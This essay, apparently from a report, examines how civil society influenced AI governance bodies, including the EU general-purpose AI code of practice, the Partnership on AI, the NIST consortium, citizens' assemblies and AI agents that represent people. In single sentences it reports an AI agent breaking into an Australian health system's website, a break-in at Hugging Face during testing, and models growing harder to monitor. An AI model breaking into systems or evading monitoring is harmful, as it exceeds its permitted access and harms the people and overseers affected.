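This is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* summarises the drafters' own reason for it. People use general-purpose models in ways that the developer can't know about, so the drafters thought the companies building particular products should be responsible for human rights violations. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants can test it for bias on those applicants much better than OpenAI can.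 But if the bias comes from the model's training data, the bank may not be able to remove it.

The Act's definition of systemic risk supports both sides. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models, which may exclude discrimination, because much weaker models can also discriminate. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights.

Seven MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to protest that checking for risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The final code is a compromise. It has a fixed list of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also draw up their own list of risks that could be systemic, and must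 consider fundamental rights, among other subjects, when they do. A developer can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination and assess that risk no further, which it can't do for biological weapons.

In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led work on the Act, says that developers won "important concessions" and that MEPs secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He had an interest in claiming success, but the change between the third draft and the final code supports his account. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four listed risks.

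### What the companies failed to remove

Outside evaluation fared better. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included a measure on independent expert assessments. Industry bodies were still calling such assessments burdensome when the third draft appeared, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, but the final code kept them, with exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluators. The second exception could become a large loophole if developers set the qualifications very high.

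The code also forbids signatories from retaliating, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally lets a company delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024. A connection is plausible but unproven. Bommasani, who co-wrote the proposal, was vice-chair of the code's group on transparency and copyright, but that group didn't write this chapter.

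The code is far more specific about incidents than the White House Accord is. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report on a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Several companies and governments thought the code demanded too much. The American government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose it, according to Euronews (2025). *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that 44 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year delay shortly before the rules took effect. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

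The changes between drafts are a better guide to whether the chairs got the balance right than the complaints from both sides. Companies have a reason to complain about almost any rule that costs them money, and campaigners have a reason to ask for more than they expect. Developers gained a good deal between the second and third drafts, especially on discrimination and copyright, and by July MEPs and civil society had reversed some of those gains.

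### Who signed and what the AI Office has done since

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither Meta nor any of the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models is on the list. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while other companies have to show it another way.

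Civil society had a smaller part once the text was final. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the code. In July 2026 the taskforce discussed clauses that let a developer take more risk if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office said developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Independent researchers and campaigners weren't members, though they would probably have had a lot to say about what counts as exceptional.

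Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office still prefers technical discussions with developers, and may use these powers when discussions aren't enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models.

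Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions, and the companies have to take them more seriously than a letter from a charity, but the companies also supply the answers. Three civil society groups, joined by two MEPs and several researchers, asked EU leaders that month to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

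The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when some of the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that this exemption left it unclear whether the AI Office could act on the July break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Office is short of staff too. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 employees, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more.

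Outsiders can still take part in some ways. Anyone can use an official tool to report alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the office supervises, and employees can report their own company securely. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports enforcement. A separate Advisory Forum can give advice but can't investigate or fine anyone. In November it elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and one from a Portuguese AI company.

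### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI began in 2016 without the backing of any law. The large technology companies founded it and paid to set it up, and foundations later contributed. From 2017 its board had equal numbers of members from companies and from outside them. Partnership on AI's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020) shows that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was still chairing the board in December 2020. By then the Partnership had more than 100 member organisations, and over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, but this majority did not put civil society in charge.

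Access Now, a digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI about a year before resigning in October 2020. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help create and enforce ways to hold companies accountable, and warned that ethical principles needed binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, it acknowledged that it had learned from other members, but complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership hadn't changed the attitudes of member companies.

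The letter also described a specific disagreement over facial recognition. Access Now wanted a ban and concluded that the Partnership was unlikely ever to support one, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Access Now was probably right, because a body that relies on agreement among its members can publish advice on using a technology carefully, but it can hardly call for a ban on something that several of them sell.

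In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon stopped selling the technology to police for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell it to American police forces until there was a federal law. The companies acted during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, after years of criticism from researchers and campaigners. These measures fell well short of a ban, but they went further than anything the companies had agreed to inside the Partnership.

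The Partnership on AI saw the same year differently and praised successes in building consensus in its annual report. Both accounts can be true, because members can agree most easily on things that require little of them. The Partnership has also produced useful guidance, including a voluntary framework, published in 2023, for labelling and disclosing AI-generated media. OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS were among the framework's first supporters.

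A group that leaves can no longer argue from inside. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the EU process before the code was finished, while others stayed. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let the organisers claim approval, but that leaving might lower the minimum standards further. The case for staying was stronger in the EU process because the code would affect how officials enforced a law. Access Now gave up much less by leaving a body that could only make recommendations.

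### The US institute's consortium

In February 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a consortium with more than 200 members. NIST is the federal agency that runs CAISI, which was then called the US AI Safety Institute. The consortium had working groups on generative AI risks, synthetic content, tests of dangerous capabilities, red teaming, and safety and security. METR's Beth Barnes was among those who welcomed it. NIST's current list of members is varied and includes Amazon, Anthropic, Boeing, the Baylor College of Medicine, Black in AI, the evaluator Apollo Research and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids.

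NIST published guidance on several of these subjects in 2024 and early 2025 and invited the public to comment on drafts. Any company could ignore the guidance, and readers can't easily tell which passages, if any, came from consortium members. Influence on the EU code is much easier to trace because anyone can compare its drafts with the lobbying papers.

Members had little control over the consortium's purpose. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST's new agreement for members had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". The institute took its present name that June. In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name. The new goals include promoting American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). One of the consortium's six task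 groups still deals with risks. Another is working on a "zero draft" about testing, a first version of a standard that NIST can pass to the private bodies that write standards.

MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that existing members didn't have to reapply but did have to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. A group that had joined to work on fairness therefore had to accept goals it hadn't chosen or leave. An elected government is entitled to change what its agencies work on, but the change shows that a long membership list does little to protect anyone's priorities when the host alone decides the body's purpose.

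### Where outsiders' influence came from

| | EU code of practice | Partnership on AI | NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Thirteen independent experts | Staff, with help from members | NIST staff, with help from members |
| Public drafts | Yes, three | For some guidance | For much of NIST's guidance |
| Duty to answer each comment | No | No | No |
| Legal force | Indirect, through the AI Act | None | None |

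The EU code is where outsiders had the most influence, apparently in large part because its drafts were public. Campaigners and MEPs could see that discrimination had moved to the optional group, object before the text was final, and then check how the chairs responded. If the Commission had published only the July version, outsiders would not have known about the move and could not have asked for it to be reversed.

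Public drafts probably wouldn't have been enough without the law. The Commission had to pay attention to MEPs who had negotiated the Act, and developers cared about the wording, and lobbied so hard over it, because it would affect how officials judged them. They could threaten not to sign, and one participant said that a code without their signatures would be "a joke". The threat was weaker than it looked, since a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to satisfy the Act.

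Drafting the text gave people more influence than commenting on it. The thirteen independent experts who drafted it could keep outside evaluation in over industry's objections, which neither Article 19 nor Google could have done alone. The AI Office's choice of those experts, which it made by itself, was therefore among the most important decisions in the process.

None of the three bodies had to explain what it did with each suggestion. American agencies that make binding rules must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. A similar duty would have slowed the chairs, and they had already missed the May 2025 deadline. But the AI Office could have grouped similar comments and published a short answer to each group, which would also have made it easier to check the consultants' summaries.

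The gains in Brussels may be temporary, because the chairs described the code as a bridge until formal European standards replace it. The committee that writes technical standards under the AI Act draws most of its members from industry, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Academics and civil society groups are allowed to join, but few have the money or know that they can.

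## How to tell whether participation has influence, and designs that aim for it

Suppose a committee writing standards for AI in welfare offices has one free seat. If the aim is accuracy, the seat should go to the person who would notice the most that the other members miss, perhaps a caseworker who has used such software for years. If the aim is legitimacy, someone whose benefits depend on the software has a claim to the seat even if they would add no new facts. An organiser who confuses these aims may treat a panel of professors as democratic or expect benefit claimants to find programming errors.

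### Why being affected might give someone a say

Developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them and who get none of the profit. Supporters of wider participation argue that these people should have a say, because expertise can't settle whether they ought to accept the risks.

Taken literally, this principle gives almost everyone on Earth a say in every frontier release. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that it leads to giving everybody a vote on practically everything. A more workable version gives people more say the more they stand to lose. Himmelreich's objection, that elected governments already do this job, is strong where voters can see what their government has decided and can reverse it. It is weaker for people abroad. Australians, for example, had no vote in the country whose laws governed the OpenAI agent that broke into their health system's website.

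Austin thinks AI governance must at a minimum be representative, transparent and accountable. A consultation can easily meet the first two conditions but fail the third if the organiser is free to ignore the results.

### Arnstein's ladder and participation-washing

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on involving residents in urban renewal. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked forms of participation by how much power they gave residents. The AI examples here are new:

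| Arnstein's group | Rungs, from the bottom | What it might look like at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | A panel that exists for publicity, or sessions to calm critics down |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | A published safety report, a survey, or a few advisory seats |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | A shared veto over releases, a majority of the votes, or full control |

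Most of the summits and consultations on AI belong in the middle group. But the ladder measures only power, so higher rungs look better whatever the purpose of participation. A nurse who reports invented sentences in medical notes may want the company to read her report but have no wish to run the company. Consultation can be enough when the purpose is accuracy, but it rarely satisfies people who claim a right to a say.

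In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing". They object to empty consultations and to participation that uses people's work without acknowledging it, as when web users prove they are human by labelling pictures that a company can use for training. They want organisations to treat such contributions as work, get people's consent and pay them.

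The charge is hard to prove from outside a company, because a sincere company that rejected every proposal for good reasons could look exactly like a cynical one unless it published those reasons.

### What the AI Pluralism Index can measure

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents an index that scores AI developers on published evidence. It gives equal weight to participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. A feedback form earns no credit, but a public consultation can earn full credit if people from several world regions could take part and the developer publishes what participants proposed, what it decided, and why.

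Evidence on an indicator is often missing, so each developer gets three scores. Suppose one of the four areas has ten indicators, and public documents cover only four of them, with scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 for those four alone, 0.2 if the six unknowns count as 0, and 0.8 if they count as 1.

In the pilot, which used evidence collected up to September 2025, OpenAI scored highest, at 0.32 out of 1, followed by Anthropic at 0.20. Google DeepMind, Mistral and Stability AI scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta about 0.14. These scores exclude indicators that lacked public evidence. Public evidence covered about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI, 28% for Anthropic, and 18% for the median developer. If the gaps are spread evenly across the four areas, OpenAI's full score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78, so the ranking is weak evidence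 that OpenAI gives outsiders more influence.

BigScience, in which more than 1,000 volunteer researchers built an open language model together, scored about the same as Meta, which is a strange result for an index of pluralism. Mushkani acknowledges that the index under-represents community projects and misses practices that leave no public record, and that a company could publish documents without changing how it works. It is also hard to tell from the index whether a company consulted people about anything important, because a well-documented consultation on a chatbot's tone might score as well as one on whether to release a dangerous model.

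### Four questions about a consultation

A simpler test is to ask:

- What was still undecided when the organiser asked for people's views?
- What did they propose?
- What changed because of it?
- Did the organiser explain its refusals?

The British events before Bletchley do badly on the first question, since the government had already published the summit's objectives. The third question is the hardest to answer, because an organiser can adopt a proposal it was going to adopt anyway. An organiser can also reasonably refuse a proposal, but explaining why lets other people judge whether the reason was good.

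Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* is a good test case because its researchers published a lot about it. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. They trained one model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's own.

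| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What was undecided? | The principles for an experimental model. Anthropic presented the exercise as research, with no commitment to use the results in its products |
| What did people propose? | About half the ideas matched Anthropic's list. The public's list put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for disabled people |
| What changed? | The experimental model, and later one principle on disability rights in the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024 |
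| Did Anthropic explain its refusals? | It showed which statements had too little support, but apparently didn't explain why it left other popular principles out of Claude's constitution |

The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as capable as the other model. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the Yale political theorist Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison of small models. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution. Landemore says a small internal team wrote the new one with input from the model and a few outside experts, but none from the public.

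OpenAI did better on the fourth question in 2025. It had roughly 1,000 people judge answers to contested requests, compared their views with its written rules for its models, and published the changes it made and its reasons for postponing others. It still chose the requests and made every decision itself.

Adding participants doesn't necessarily give them more influence. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, according to Landemore. No particular decision seems to have depended on the answers.

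### Landemore's assembly on the pace of AI

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* describes the aim as bringing together a group broadly representative of all walks of life to seek agreement among a large majority. Snohomish County in Washington state recently held an assembly on how its local government should use AI. Over three weekends, 40 randomly selected residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

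In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, who had attended the Columbia Convening, proposed a global assembly. Dario Amodei had already called for a slower pace and Sam Altman had agreed, but Landemore and Tang argued that agreement wouldn't be enough, because each company and government fears that the others will keep racing.

They compare this to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each developer, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. A developer should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all its rivals will. If it has one rival, and thinks that rival is 90% likely to slow down, it should slow down too. If it has five such rivals, acting independently, the chance that all of them slow down is 59%, so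 it should race, even though everyone would prefer the shared slowdown.

Developers in this position need assurance about each other more than they need punishment. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness that every side believes. Outside evaluators could provide some of the verification, but the developers choose those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, which wouldn't reassure a rival government. Their proposed assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the developers and national governments. Its power would come mainly from its credibility. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier suggested giving citizens formal power by adding an assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the appointed members with one, according to Democracy Without Borders.

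The stag hunt is the weakest part of the argument. If winning the race alone is worth 5 instead of 3, a developer does best by racing even when certain that everyone else will slow down. Assurance then makes cheating more tempting, and only enforcement helps. American officials who talk about winning "absolutely" may see the race this way.

Selecting members is also difficult. A lottery for 500 places among the world's population would choose about 86 people from China and 20 from the United States. The US government might not trust that assembly, and members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to speak. Weighting seats by country could correct this imbalance, but somebody would have to negotiate the weights.

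The usual objection that members lack competence is easier to answer, because they would judge only how much risk is acceptable, while experts would measure the risk. But whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing papers would have a lot of influence, so their independence would matter as much as that of whoever runs the lottery.

Speed is a serious problem, and Landemore had addressed it in her August essay. She would first consult hundreds of millions of people through the companies' own chatbots, which could within months produce a draft statement on what AI is for. People would then improve the draft in live online discussions, and local and national assemblies would lead up to a global assembly that could replace the draft. The first stage depends heavily on the companies whose power the process is meant to check. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that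 25 leading models often showed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed, so their summaries could distort what people said. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But that correction took more than a century in some countries, so the comparison is not very reassuring if the main reason for the first stage is that time is short.

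*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before any emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and that an assembly could later review whether they acted legitimately. Neither step would slow the emergency response itself.

Nobody would have to obey the assembly. Landemore expects a global AI constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners cite. She also wants to deny those who refuse to take part access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. That could pressure a small developer, but the United States and its largest companies control much of what she would withhold.

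An organisation to run such an assembly partly exists. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent global assembly was being set up, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI, which Connected by Data helps to run, is campaigning to include citizens' deliberation in international AI governance and has sent recommendations for the next UN Dialogue.

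### AI agents that speak for people

Assemblies take time because people have to listen and talk. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could talk on people's behalf. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, had 746 Americans divide a budget between four priorities on an AI safety topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

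Each participant tried three processes in random order. In direct discussion, they argued with four AI agents playing other people. In the pluralistic version, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the baseline, a single AI model interviewed them, took account of four simulated interviews and wrote the budget. Average satisfaction out of 10 was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the pluralistic version and 6.1 for the baseline. Participants considered the pluralistic version about as fair as direct discussion.

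The paper emphasises that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the baseline and direct discussion. This figure comes from one questionnaire. It was about 58% when participants compared the three processes directly, and about 40% based on the ratings they gave during each process. Participants never had a discussion with another human, and they split evenly on whether they would prefer one to having an agent. No real budget depended on the outcome, so the experiment measured how people felt about the process but couldn't measure their influence on a decision.

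In nearly 6,000 further discussions, all with simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents based on Claude had more influence than those based on four other models. Confident speakers have a similar advantage at ordinary meetings, but with agents, someone could buy the advantage or get it by copying a prompt. Of the 746 participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

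Anthis and colleagues want agents to extend human participation, and warn against using them to replace it. They suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that a company can't show the public. This would get around the confidentiality problem, but the people represented couldn't read the discussion or check that their agents had argued on their behalf.

A company could also skip the interviews and simulate the public entirely. In the essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize such substitutes. One of the study's results supports their concern. When agents representing simulated people wrote open-ended policies in 1,000 discussions, they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real people with jobs or benefits at stake would probably be much harder to satisfy.

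### Why some groups stay outside

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, a group of civil society organisations called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of supporters in its title. The statement, which appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), says the moratorium should last until there is:

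- independent certification of models before release
- disclosure of spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests
- a duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict limits on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

A group that wants development to stop has little reason to help write better rules for continuing it. The signatories also think voluntary commitments have failed, because companies speed up again after each warning. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) similarly distinguishes believing the companies' warnings from trusting the companies to regulate themselves.

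Somebody has to write the certification standards that would end the moratorium. If evaluators and people who know the affected sectors stay outside, that job will probably fall to the companies and governments that the signatories distrust.

Outside groups also compete for attention. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four other open letters from 2026. In one, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help secure more time for safety work. Two were about independent evaluation. The fourth was about human rights and had 84 signatories, mainly from outside the West. All four called for independent oversight, but they had few signatories in common and their organisers had worked separately. Pielemeier's organisation co-leads the project behind the human rights letter, so he has an interest in more coordination, but a government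 can ignore four separate requests more easily than one joint request.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. The case looks difficult because private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, and a future catastrophe hasn't caused any such loss. But the companies can't ignore a lawsuit the way organisers can ignore responses to a consultation, and a judge who rejects it will normally have to explain why.
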